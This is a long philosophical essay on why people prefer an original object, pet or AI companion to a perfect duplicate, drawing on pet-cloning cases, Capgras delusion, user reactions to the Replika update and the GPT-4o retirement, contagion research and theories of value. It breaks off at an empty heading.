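Balzer Vigil also describes Kelly Anderson, whose cat Chai died in 2017 at the age of five. Anderson wanted Chai back, and the next morning she arranged to have her cloned at a discounted price of $25,000. The clone, Belle, arrived in 2021. Anderson says the two cats have exactly the same temperament, and both boss her other animals around. But Chai was ill and isolated as a kitten and took no interest in anyone except Anderson, while Belle has gone to bars and breweries and is much more outgoing. Anderson now says cloning does not bring a pet back, and compares it to getting an identical twin later. She thinks the long wait helped, because by then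 she had grieved for Chai and could appreciate Belle as a different cat.

Anderson is happy with Belle, but a disappointed owner could complain that the clone behaves differently from the dead animal, or that it behaves the same and still isn't that animal. Only the second complaint would show that she had cared about the individual animal, but actual clones nearly always give owners grounds for the first.

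The decision to clone a pet may be better evidence of what owners value than how the clone turns out. Balzer Vigil points out that an owner who wants the same personality could search for an existing animal that looks and behaves like the old one, and might well get a closer match for less money. People who pay $50,000 for a clone instead may want an animal that came from their own pet's body. They would then be valuing the animal's origin, much as people value a sweater that a film star has worn. But they may just overestimate how much of personality is genetic, which cloning companies' marketing probably encourages.

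The psychologist Jesse Bering writes in Scientific American's *Would Your Clone Have Its Own Soul* that he would gladly clone his dead dog, Kit. He knows that the puppy would be a separate animal, but he expects to feel as though it were Kit reborn. His reaction counts against the view that everyone instinctively treats an individual's essence as impossible to copy.

Bering also reports a survey in which Rebekah Richert and Paul Harris asked 161 undergraduates about human clones. Sixty-seven per cent thought that a clone would have a mind, but only 32 per cent thought that it would have a soul. Only two-thirds of the students believed in souls at all, so the gap is less striking than it looks. The question was also whether a clone would have a soul, not whether it would have the original person's soul. A student could say yes and still think that the clone would be somebody new, which matters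 more to a grieving owner.

### The familiar face that feels wrong

A clone's owner knows that it is a different animal, however familiar it seems. People with the Capgras delusion wrongly believe that a husband, mother or friend has been replaced by an identical or nearly identical impostor. The delusion is rare and occurs in psychiatric illness and after neurological damage. *Capgras delusion for animals and inanimate objects in Parkinson's Disease* mentions earlier reports of patients who believed that animals and objects had been replaced in the same way.

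The standard explanation of Capgras starts from prosopagnosia, a disorder in which people can't tell whose face they are looking at, even if they know the person well. Yet some of them sweat slightly more when they see a familiar face, which researchers measure as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. This suggests that the brain recognises faces by two routes, one that identifies the person and another that produces an emotional response to someone familiar. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* describes Ellis and Young's proposal that Capgras is prosopagnosia in reverse. The patient can see that the woman looks exactly like his wife, but he doesn't get the usual feeling, so she seems to be a stranger.

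Ellis and Young's theory predicted that people with Capgras would not show the heightened skin response to familiar faces. According to *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, Ellis and colleagues later confirmed this. But *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* notes that evidence of this kind comes from only a handful of case studies.

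The delusion is not good evidence that the brain has a special sense for individual identity, which the patient has lost. He does distinguish between looking like his wife and being his wife, so he must think of her as more than a certain appearance, but anyone who has met identical twins can make the same kind of distinction. The second route is a poor candidate for a sense of identity because it responds to familiar faces. A perfect duplicate of the wife would have her face, and would presumably produce the same warm feeling in a healthy husband. If he learned about the duplication, he might still want his wife, but he could not have used his skin response to tell which woman she was.

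The missing feeling also doesn't fully explain the belief. A man who feels nothing when he looks at his wife could conclude that he is ill or that he no longer loves her. Deciding that she is someone else takes a further step. But Capgras suggests that a feeling of familiarity normally supports people's confidence that they are with the same individual, and that without it, seeing the right face may not be enough to convince them.

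### Companions changed by an update

Something similar seems to have happened to users of Replika, a chatbot companion app, except that their companions really had changed. In February 2023, after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors, the company removed erotic role play for everyone. The companions were still there, but they now responded to flirting with "let's change the subject".

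De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February of that year. The share of negative posts rose from about a quarter to well over a third, and the number of posts per day quadrupled. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty attributed the sadness to changes in the Replika, and 40 to having lost it completely. This suggests that many users were mourning someone they thought was gone, but many others were upset about what their companion would no longer do.

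The researchers had also asked 120 Replika users how they would feel if various things ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, users expected to mourn their Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47) or any other technology in the survey. They did not expect to be significantly more disappointed about losing their Replika than about losing a favourite app or car, so they seem to have been thinking of more than inconvenience when they said they would mourn it. But the researchers distributed the survey through Replika's own online communities, which probably attract the most devoted users.

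To test what causes the mourning, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected them, and others read that it thought and acted as before. Half of each group also read that the company let users go back to the original companion. The numbers are average mourning scores out of 100.

| After the update | No way back | Users can go back |
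|---|---|---|
| The companion is cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| The companion is the same as before | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for the cold companion, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap between the cold companion and an unchanged one. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companies would do better to avoid such changes. Participants only read that they could go back, and they may have been answering about the cold companion in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show how people feel once they have the old one again. The Reddit data don't show this either, because they stop in February 2023 and Replika restored the feature for existing users in March.

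The participants in the second row had a companion that behaved exactly as before, yet they mourned more when they could return to "the original". The researchers suggest that the offer made them suspect a hidden difference. If so, hearing that an original existed was enough to make some people doubt a companion that seemed the same.

De Freitas and colleagues think that users mourn because they feel that the companion's identity has been lost, but one of their own experiments complicates this. In it, 302 users each imagined one of three updates. Users whose companion had become much better at understanding language rated its identity as far more disrupted than users whose companion had not changed (46 against 18 out of 100), but they mourned only slightly more (21 against 14). Mourning averaged 40 among users whose companion could now be in love with over 600 other users at once. Apparently,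 people can think that a companion is no longer quite the same without minding very much, but they do mind when it stops treating them as special.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. It brought GPT-4o back within days after users protested, then retired it in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. In about 27 per cent of them, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in about 13 per cent they said they depended on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said goodbye to an AI friend named Hugh. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

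Much of what users said was about behaviour. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions that they called the newer models "cold," "robotic" and "soulless". Someone who misses GPT-4o's warmth could in principle be satisfied by an equally warm new model. Rui's user seems to want more, since he or she ties Rui's identity to one particular model. Users also complained about loss of choice. Posts that mentioned it were nearly twice as likely to demand rights, but not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment.

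Replika users reacted to its update with something more like grief than ChatGPT users did to the change to GPT-5. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison in which Replika users expressed more sadness and spoke more often of having lost the companion's whole persona. This may be because they were more likely to think of the chatbot as a partner. In both groups, users who thought of it that way were more likely to want the old version back.

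Restoring GPT-4o did not end the protest. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that people also objected to changes made while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The restoration was therefore incomplete, and it was also temporary, so we can't tell from the protest whether a full and lasting restoration would have satisfied people.

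Offering hope of restoration may make things worse. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users who believe a change to an AI companion is reversible can get stuck repeatedly trying to fix it, while those who end the relationship themselves find more closure. *Disrupted Companionship*, a 2026 study of several platforms, cites research in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss.

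Users also disagree about what the companion is. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, Jaime Banks collected responses from 58 users. According to Lai's summary of the findings, some tried to "reincarnate" the persona on another service, while others thought it had died with the app. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of new regulation in China, describes users who doubted whether a companion was still the same one after its data was transferred.

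People who tried to move their Soulmate elsewhere treated it more like a novel, which can outlast its manuscript, than like a ring. Rui's user seems to be in between, because GPT-4o was never one particular object. Many people could talk to it at once, and in the posts Lai quotes, users ask for the model back without caring which computer it runs on. They may want both a shared past and the right kind of thing, as Putnam's ring owners wanted real gold.

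AI companions allow a direct test of this because software, unlike a wedding ring, can be copied exactly. With a user's consent, a company could copy her companion, including its memory of every conversation, to a second account, then tell her which was the original and that it was about to delete one. If she didn't mind which, she would be attached to a character and a shared history that either copy could carry on. If she insisted on keeping the original, she would be treating her companion as most people treat a wedding ring, even though the copy would remember her just as well.

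## The case for correcting the preference

A woman who insists on her original ring when someone offers her a perfect duplicate may simply be making a mistake. The argument for this has three premises:

1. People prefer an original to a perfect duplicate because they believe that there is something in the original that is missing from the copy.
2. No such thing exists.
3. A preference that depends on a false belief gives nobody a reason to satisfy it.

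If all this is right, the only reason to make sure the woman gets the original is to spare her feelings, and she might be better off without the preference.

The claim about false beliefs fits ordinary cases, though it sounds harsh. Suppose a thirsty man asks for a drink from a bottle he thinks is full of water, but his friend knows it is full of bleach. The friend has no reason to pour him a glass, because the man wants water. The claim applies only if the preference still depends on the belief, however. Someone may take up the cello because she read that it raises intelligence, find out that it doesn't, and keep playing because she has come to love it. So it matters what people would want if they lost the belief, not only how they came to want it.

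The argument also has to use "something" in the same sense throughout. If it means a hidden quality in the metal, the original presumably has none, but many people may not believe it has one. If it includes having been at the wedding, nearly everyone correctly believes that the original has it. The argument therefore works only against people whose preference depends on a hidden quality, not on the object's history. Whether an object's history can give it value is a separate question.

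### An instinct for avoiding disease

The Canadian Armed Forces once burned the uniform of a convicted serial killer, although they usually pass used equipment on to other personnel. Fedotova and Rozin (2018), in *Contamination, association, or social communication*, mention this as an example of how far people will go to avoid what a bad person has touched. Someone who thinks such reactions are errors can argue that they come from an evolved tendency to avoid infection. For most of human history, people who kept away from the sick and their belongings were less likely to catch a disease. Failing to avoid an infected person could be fatal, while avoiding a healthy one did little harm, so natural selection would have favoured avoiding too much over avoiding too little. On this view, people recoil from a sterilised sweater because the tendency still operates when there is no risk of infection.

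There is some evidence for such a tendency. *Disease avoidance as a functional basis for stigmatization* (2011) points out that other animals also avoid diseased members of their own species, and that people in most cultures avoid those with disease-related stigmas. In *Behavioral avoidance of contagious and non-contagious adults*, LoBue, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed 90 students what looked like a live video of two women working at separate desks. One of the women coughed and blew her nose in one version, had a protective boot and crutches in another, and seemed healthy in a third. The women then left, and the experimenter took each student to the room and told them to sit anywhere. Eighty per cent avoided that woman's desk when she seemed to have a cold and 70 per cent when she seemed to have a broken leg, compared with 37 per cent when she seemed healthy.

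A broken leg isn't contagious, so the students may have been overreacting to a sign that something was wrong with her. But they may also have thought she would come back and need the desk. LoBue and colleagues describe earlier research on behaviour as mixed. In one study they cite, people were more willing to touch a bandage from a disgusting injury if the injury was not infectious. In *Facial disfigurement is treated like an infectious disease*, Ryan, Oaten and colleagues had 98 people handle props they had seen used by a healthy person, someone with a facial birthmark or someone with influenza. People treated the birthmark much like influenza.

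Disease avoidance is therefore a plausible explanation of why people dislike a villain's sweater. It also fits Fedotova and Rozin's point that people in Western samples show negative contagion much more often and more strongly than positive contagion. But it doesn't explain well why people *want* Marilyn Monroe's dress, and it doesn't explain a child's attachment to a blanket at all. It doesn't fully explain the aversion to the villain's sweater either. Fedotova and Rozin cite research in which most people thought cleaning would remove the taint of illness, but cleaning did much less for the taint of an evil person. If the aversion were only a misfiring fear of germs, we might expect cleaning to help about as much in both cases.

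### What a debunking argument needs

Even a complete explanation of where a preference came from would not by itself show that the preference is mistaken. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

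A debunking argument tries to undermine a judgement by pointing to its cause. It needs a causal claim, that a certain process produced the judgement, and an epistemic claim, that this process does not reliably lead to true judgements. Applied to originals, the argument would be that disease avoidance produced the preference for them and is no guide to what is worth having.

The epistemic claim is hard to interpret here. Whether baobabs are native to Australia does not depend on what anyone thinks, but there may be no similar fact about how much a ring ought to matter to its owner. Dale and Saad note that nobody would try to debunk etiquette by explaining its origins, because people's attitudes settle what good manners are. If how much the ring ought to matter to its owner likewise depends on her attitudes, the cause of her attachment can't show that it is mistaken. But her attachment is still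 open to criticism. On some views, what matters is the attitude she would have after reflecting with full information, and learning where her attachment came from might lead her to give it up.

Debunking arguments also risk proving too much. Natural selection presumably explains why parents care more about their own children than about other people's. If an evolutionary cause were enough to discredit a preference, parents would have no good reason to care more about their own. The critic needs what Dale and Saad call a local argument, one that undermines a particular set of values without undermining the rest. Such an argument works for the sterilised sweater, because fear of infection is pointless when there is nothing to catch, but not for the ring, because the woman was never trying to avoid infection.

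Dale and Saad's main concern is AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on appropriate values. An AI meant to serve the preferences people would have with full information may have to take debunking arguments into account. But an AI that learned to reject human bias against animals as a product of tribalism might go on to reject the importance of friends and family.

### A swap that nobody discovers

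The critic can also leave causes aside and ask what difference the original makes. Suppose a burglar replaces the woman's ring with a perfect duplicate, melts down the original and tells no one. She wears the duplicate for the rest of her life, thinks of her wedding when she looks at it, and leaves it to her daughter. Nobody's experience is worse than it would have been with the original. If she has lost nothing, the critic says, she had nothing to gain from keeping the original. This argument would work even if the original did contain an essence, as long as the essence never affected anyone.

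The argument assumes, though, that nothing can be bad for people unless it affects their experience. A man who never discovers his wife's long affair may have exactly the same experiences as a man whose wife is faithful, but most people would presumably rather be the second man. The critic can answer that the husband cares about how his wife feels about him, which the affair shows, whereas a ring has no feelings about its owner. That is a real difference, but once the critic allows that some undetected facts matter, the secret swap no longer shows that the ring's identity doesn't matter.

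The case helps the critic more if the woman eventually finds out. She will probably be upset, and apart from her anger at the burglar, that will be only because she cares which ring she has. Somebody without the preference could keep wearing the duplicate without minding. This is a practical reason to lose the preference, whether or not it rests on a mistake. It is not a very strong reason, because the preference also gives her pleasure for as long as she has the original ring or thinks she does.

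### Links with stigma and prejudice

The same habits of thought also seem to do harm elsewhere, which is a further reason to suspect the preference. *A Contagious Other?*, a paper on attitudes to mental illness, mentions research in which people saw clothes worn by someone with HIV as contagious too. *How does disgust regulate social rejection?* explains that disgust errs towards false alarms, so people avoid groups that pose no threat of disease. People can also exploit this tendency. According to *Disease avoidance as a functional basis for stigmatization*, linking a label to signs of disease can improve hygiene, but it can also be used to vilify racial groups.

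Essentialism has a similar record. In the 1950s, the psychologist Gordon Allport suggested that prejudice grows out of the belief that members of a group share an inborn nature. *Essentialism promotes children's inter-ethnic bias* cites many studies linking such beliefs to stereotypes and negative attitudes among adults. *Relationship Between Ethnic Essentialism and Psychological Compatibility* adds that people with essentialist beliefs are less likely to seek contact with other groups. It also describes a study in which Jewish children who had heard essentialist ideas about race showed more prejudice against Arabs. This study is better evidence that essentialism leads to prejudice than the adult studies are, because prejudiced adults might adopt essentialism to justify how they already feel. A critic could expect rigid beliefs about the sexes to encourage prejudice too.

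But the connection depends on which essentialist belief people hold and who holds it. *When the Minority Thinks “Essentially” Like the Majority* studied what Black respondents thought about White people. The respondents were more willing to believe that bodily traits are inborn than that behaviour is, and only the belief about behaviour predicted prejudice. In *The (Biological or Cultural) Essence of Essentialism*, people who thought that culture fixes what a group is like were more likely to favour hierarchies between groups, with a correlation of 0.33 among 165 mostly White participants. Among 82 non-White participants, the correlation was only 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

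A bigger problem with applying these findings to the ring is that they concern an essence the members of a group supposedly share. Like the essence of skunks, a shared essence can't explain why anyone prefers one individual to another. Prejudice and attachment to a ring could still both come from a general belief in hidden natures, but none of these studies tested whether people who treasure originals are more prejudiced than people who don't. The link with contagion is closer, since avoiding a murderer's laundered sweater looks like the same reaction as avoiding an HIV patient's laundered shirt. But a person could learn to stop avoiding the shirt and still treasure her grandmother's ring.

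### Whether the preference depends on a belief

The argument also requires that people believe in the hidden quality. Fedotova and Rozin ran three studies to test whether other motives could explain negative contagion. In one, they asked 131 Americans whether they would rather hold an English dictionary that Hitler had owned and used or a brand-new copy of *Mein Kampf*. Forty-seven per cent chose *Mein Kampf* and 43 per cent chose the dictionary, although 69 per cent said *Mein Kampf* was the stronger reminder of Hitler. So a good many people must have preferred to hold the stronger reminder, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to avoid thinking about him.

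Another study tested the idea that contact matters because it strengthens the association between two things. People remembered pairs of pictured objects no better when the objects were touching than when they were only close together. In the last study, people still preferred to wear gloves to handle a tainted object they were going to destroy, although destroying it should already have made clear that they rejected it.

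These results suggest that association and the wish to send a signal are partial explanations at best, but they don't establish that people believe in an essence. Somebody could dislike holding Hitler's dictionary solely because of its history with him. Fedotova and Rozin themselves distinguish between avoiding an object and believing that something has passed into it.

Many people also keep their reaction while denying the belief. *Head versus heart* describes an experiment in which people watched someone pour sugar from a shop-bought packet into two clean bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label as cyanide. Most were more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle with the cyanide label, though they had stuck it on themselves and could hardly have thought the sugar was poisonous.

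Risen (2016), in *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, calls this acquiescence. Many psychologists think that people have a fast, intuitive process and a slower, more deliberate one that checks it. They had generally assumed that when the slower process detects an error, it also corrects it. Risen separates detecting an error from correcting it, so that people can recognise that an intuition is wrong and still go along with it. Medical Xpress' *The power of magical thinking* (2015) gives the example of sports fans who wear a lucky shirt on game day, even though they know that clothing can't affect how the team plays. *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* looked for acquiescence in four studies, which included blackjack, a lottery game and a football coach's decision.

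A critic of the preference for originals can say that the woman with the ring is acquiescing too. She knows there is nothing special in the gold, but her intuition that there is remains so strong that she goes along with it. Her preference would then be a bias that persists after the belief behind it is gone, and denying the belief would not justify the preference.

Alternatively, her preference may never have rested on the belief. A blackjack player wants to win, so if he follows a hunch that he knows is bad, he fails by his own standards. The fan's superstition also involves a prediction, that the shirt will help the team. The woman wants this ring without predicting anything, and it is not clear what other aim of hers the preference frustrates. Both readings therefore fit the evidence that people keep a preference after they deny the belief. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether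 she wishes she could stop caring. According to *Head versus heart*, participants often laugh at themselves or almost apologise when they admit to magical reactions. If ring owners don't do this, that would suggest they see their preference as a value rather than a lapse.

Philosophers disagree about whether acquiescence involves belief. Ichino (2018), in *Superstitious Confabulations*, argues that it usually doesn't, because beliefs respond to evidence and people don't keep a belief once they recognise that it is false. She thinks superstitious attitudes are more like imaginings. Andrew Huddleston counts some of them as beliefs, such as his own "belief" that failing to make eye contact during a toast brings seven years of bad sex. He argues that we could not otherwise criticise them as irrational. If Ichino is right, a woman who merely imagines that her marriage is in the ring has no false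 belief to correct. Ichino still thinks such attitudes can be criticised if they make people miserable or lead them to treat others badly. That seems a fair objection to avoiding an HIV patient's clothes but not to treasuring a ring.

### What remains after the truth

If the preference for originals is a mistake, it should fade when people know all the facts. To test this, researchers can give people those facts, correct any false belief about a hidden quality, and measure how much of the preference remains.

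In *Head versus heart*, researchers asked 152 potential jurors in Philadelphia about a new sweater that a convicted murderer had worn for a day and that had then been thoroughly laundered. They would have to wear it for three hours, alone in their room. Only 13 per cent were indifferent between wearing this sweater and an ordinary new one, but 66 per cent said they would pay nothing to avoid wearing it. The researchers conclude that money makes people less prone to magical thinking, which suits the view that the reaction is a bias people drop when it costs them money.

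A simpler explanation is that a slight preference is enough to settle a free choice but may not be worth a dollar. The effect also varied. When students considered a holiday flat that a murderer had once rented, 38 per cent ignored that history when naming a price and 34 per cent when stating a preference, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the researchers changed the question rather than anyone's beliefs, the experiment can't show what people would want after losing a belief.

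Liao and colleagues did give people information, though for a different purpose. Their comparison at the Grayson Perry exhibition mostly failed, but in the online version nobody could go back and change an answer. Online, people who had already read how the tapestries were made averaged 4.95 out of 7 on the statements about Perry's essence, compared with 4.96 for people who had not yet read it. Telling people how a thing was made is apparently not enough to change what they say about its essence. They may not have meant anything that those facts could contradict. Liao and colleagues say it is "not obvious" that contagion effects are irrational, and mention the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer's argument in defence of caring about what somebody has touched.

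A proper test would need to change the belief that objects hold something of their owners, and check that it had changed. Researchers could ask people what they think is in an object they treasure, and how much they would give up to keep it instead of a perfect duplicate. Half would then learn why objects seem to hold something of their owners and why there is no reason to think they do, while the other half read about something unrelated. The explanation would have to avoid casting doubt on the object's history, because someone who came to doubt that her ring was at the wedding would have lost a true belief as well. Everyone would answer the same questions again straight away, and once more some months later to check whether the old intuition had come back.

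Suppose the people who gave up the belief valued the original at $80 more than the duplicate before and $60 more afterward, while the other group's valuations stayed the same. About a quarter of their preference would have depended on the belief, and the argument would give them no reason to abandon the rest. Some of the remaining $60 could be acquiescence, so the researchers should also ask whether people would get rid of the feeling if they could.

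## The case for respecting the preference

A woman who wants the original ring because it was at her wedding is not relying on a false belief. A critic would have to show that a ring's past is the wrong sort of thing to care about.

The past matters in other parts of life. A lender reasonably asks the man who borrowed the money to repay it, not his identical twin. Debts differ from rings because borrowing creates an obligation, but the example still shows that treating two similar things differently because of their pasts isn't always a mistake.

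But being the original doesn't add value by itself. Thomas (2021) argues in *Authenticity and Contact Value* that calling something authentic only confirms that it has a property it appears to have. People who treasure Ernest Hemingway's typewriter care whether it really belonged to him, not whether it is an authentic Royal Quiet Deluxe. So "because it's the original" is shorthand for the woman's full reason, which is that she wore this ring at her wedding.

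### Whether value can depend on the past

Moore's view of intrinsic value makes the duplicate as good as the original. His test for such value, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), is to imagine a thing existing "in absolute isolation" and ask whether its existence would be good.

The ring does badly on this test, but the test removes what the woman values, because a universe that never contained anything except one ring never contained her wedding. Suppose instead that everything except the ring vanished tomorrow. It would still be the ring that somebody wore at her wedding, and it is less obvious that it would be worth no more than its duplicate. Considering a thing in isolation is a sensible way to look for value that depends only on its internal properties, but it can't show that there is no other kind of value.

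Several philosophers give examples of another kind. Korsgaard's is the mink coat. People who want one won't take a warmer plastic parka instead, so they don't value the coat only for keeping warm. Yet they wouldn't care about coats at all if people never felt the cold. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, suggested that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable for its own sake, although its important use was in 1863. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, think people value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana just because it was hers.

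Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that a wish to feel connected to Diana may *cause* people to value her dress, but they deny a sceptic's conclusion that people value it only as a means to that feeling. They compare the dress to an untouched wilderness, which people can value even if they could never visit it. The same seems true of the dress, since an admirer who has no hope of seeing it may still be sorry to hear that it has burned.

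Someone who thinks that all value comes from people's attitudes can still agree that the original ring has a value the duplicate lacks, even if the woman is the only person who cares about its past. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen offer a comparison with chess. A move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but only because people have adopted rules that make the position count. Similarly, the woman's attachment may give the ring its value, even though she values it for its connection to her wedding.

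### The ring, a fact about it, or the marriage

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that only facts can be good for their own sake. On his view, the valuable thing is perhaps the fact that a dress of Diana's still exists, rather than the dress itself. Her ownership is part of that fact, so the fact's value depends only on what is internal to it, as Moore's tradition requires.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this gets the explanation backwards, because if it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable. They also find it hard to say whether the good fact is supposed to be that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or that nobody deliberately destroys it. They suspect that philosophers favour facts because they connect value with preferring and promoting, which are attitudes to states of affairs. But people also cherish and protect things themselves.

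Who is right makes little difference to the woman. Even if the good thing is the fact that her wedding ring still exists, melting the original and keeping the duplicate ends it.

Perhaps what she really cares about is her marriage. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, imagines a man called Rudolph who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, neither as a means nor for its own sake. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) similarly distinguishes between a memento having value other than as a means and being what people ultimately care about. This probably describes many wedding rings better than either of Korsgaard's two options, and it would explain why people may stop caring about the ring after a bitter divorce. It still favours the original, because that is the ring associated with the marriage.

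Tucker's objection in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* is more ambitious. He argues that the standard examples don't have final value on any account their defenders have given. On one account, a thing has final value only if its value doesn't derive from the value of something else. But the pen matters because it helped bring about emancipation, which was good, so its value does derive from something else. The dress fails too, since its value would be different if Diana had been a villain. Tucker concludes that such things have sentimental value, which he takes to be neither instrumental nor final. A thing has sentimental value for a particular person because of the feelings it can arouse.

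His opponents could answer that the dress has value of its own because of Diana's importance. Even if Tucker is right, this hardly weakens the woman's case. He doesn't think sentimental value is unimportant, and value for a particular person is the kind one would expect a wedding ring to have. A duplicate secretly swapped for her ring would arouse the same feelings, so it would have the same sentimental value if arousing feelings were enough. But Tucker also says that sentimental value arises from a relationship between a person and a thing, and she has the right relationship only with the original.

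### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen went further and argued that valuable things have a claim to survive simply because they exist. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person has treated the first statue as a mere container for beauty, when the statue itself deserved to be cherished.

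Suppose we can score statues for beauty, and there is only enough marble for one. A maximiser always wants the highest total. A conserver replaces an existing statue only if the new one would score at least 20 points more. (The 20 is made up, since Cohen gives no figure.)

| Situation | Maximiser | Conserver |
|---|---|---|
| A statue worth 100 exists; its marble could make one worth 105 | Replaces it | Keeps it |
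| A statue worth 105 exists; its marble could make one worth 100 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| A statue worth 100 exists; its marble could make one worth 130 | Replaces it | Replaces it |
| No statue exists yet; the marble could make one worth 100 or one worth 105 | Makes the better one | Makes the better one |

The maximiser ends up with the 105-point statue whichever came first, while the conserver keeps the statue that is already there, even when that means a total 5 points lower. No single pair of scores would make a maximiser behave like the conserver.

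*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who judges actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of final value. If the old statue's past is worth 15 points, it scores 115 and beats a new one worth 105. But suppose two countries plan to sign a treaty beneath the new statue, which would soon give it a past worth 15 points too. A maximiser would then expect the new statue to score 120 and would replace the old one, which Cohen would presumably still keep.

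Cohen argues that a person can value something because of its special relation to her, and this favours the woman's original ring. His general bias towards existing things doesn't, because both rings exist once the machine has finished, and the duplicate also has some claim to survive if it is valuable too. That bias would be a reason not to melt down the original to make a copy.

### Status quo bias

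Critics suspect that conservatism about value simply builds a familiar error into a theory, as the blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues. Psychologists and economists have found that people are more likely to choose an option when it is presented as the existing arrangement, and many of them regard this as irrational.

*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) argues that status quo bias is sometimes rational. Nebel defines the bias as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. In 1985, the Coca-Cola Company replaced its classic formula with New Coke, which had done much better in blind tastings. Customers objected anyway, and Nebel thinks this was because they opposed losing the old formula, not because they disliked the new taste.

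Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test to detect an irrational preference for the status quo. People who oppose increasing something, such as human intelligence, should consider whether they would also oppose decreasing it. If they would, they need to explain why the present level is best. Cohen's curator faces this challenge because he would refuse to exchange his 100-point statue for one worth 105 or one worth 95.

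Nebel thinks that a curator like this can meet the challenge without claiming that 100 is the ideal score. The curator's reason is that either exchange would destroy a valuable thing. That reason applies only because the statue is there, so he does prefer the status quo because it is the status quo, but that is not his whole justification. Nebel also argues that people who think rationality depends only on a person's own preferences can't easily condemn the bias, because in many experiments more information about the options apparently wouldn't remove it.

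This is a good defence of the curator, but it covers only some of the behaviour that psychologists have studied. People also stick with existing investments and health plans, and probably few of them cherish a health plan. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) avoids this problem by arguing that certain properties of a thing directly justify conserving it, which doesn't require defending status quo bias.

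Nebel himself later criticised Cohen's version. People have no reason to preserve a sandcastle for ever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. Cohen's principle can also favour the wrong object. Suppose scholars had a forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could recover the lost original only by destroying the forgery. Because the forgery exists and may have some value, the principle gives them a reason to keep it but no reason to bring back the original. Nebel thinks people should be loyal to the original. In place of Cohen's principle, he suggests that people should preserve things worth caring about for their own sake when survival is good *for* those things. This works well for people. It is harder to see how anything could be good for a ring, although Nebel is willing to say that destroying a sculpture is bad for it.

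### Love and the improved copy

Most of us would doubt that a man had loved his wife at all if he traded her for a slightly kinder copy. But if he loves her for her wit and kindness, it is hard to explain why he should turn down a copy who is just as witty and kind, and a kinder one would even be an improvement. In Plato's *Symposium*, Diotima accepts something like this conclusion. According to Nebel, she argues that one person's beauty is the same as another's, so beauty itself is what deserves love.

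Niko Kolodny argues in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that the reason for loving someone is one's relationship with them, not their qualities. A father has reason to love his daughter because she is his daughter, and he doesn't have to believe that she is cleverer or nicer than other children. The husband's reason to love his wife and stay with her is likewise the life they have shared, even if he first asked her out because of her wit. He has shared none of that life with the copy.

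This seems right but incomplete. The copy would remember the wedding as vividly as the wife does and would be miserable if the husband sent her away. He would surely owe her some kindness, even though they had never met. The case is also less clear if the wife has died and only the copy is left. Someone who thinks that memory and character make someone the same person over time could say that the marriage has continued. Kolodny's view explains why the husband should be loyal to his wife, but it doesn't explain what it takes for someone to be her.

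Christopher Grau connects love with the debate about Lincoln's pen. In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004), he argues that an irreplaceable thing has a kind of final value that rests on its extrinsic properties. In *Love and History* (2010), he defends Robert Kraut's comparison of love with Kripke's theory of names. The name "Gödel" stays attached to one man even if another man, Schmidt, better fits the description people associate with it, and love can stay attached to one person in the same way. The comparison clarifies what loving an individual could be, but it is less helpful about whether people *should* love like that, since nobody supposes that Gödel deserves his name more than Schmidt does.

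A husband who replaces his wife wrongs her, which is part of why it is shocking. Nobody can wrong a ring by replacing it, or a dead cat by cloning it. So love is good evidence that a shared past can be a reason to stay with one particular individual, but that reason may be much weaker for something that has no feelings.

### Whether a historic thing is irreplaceable

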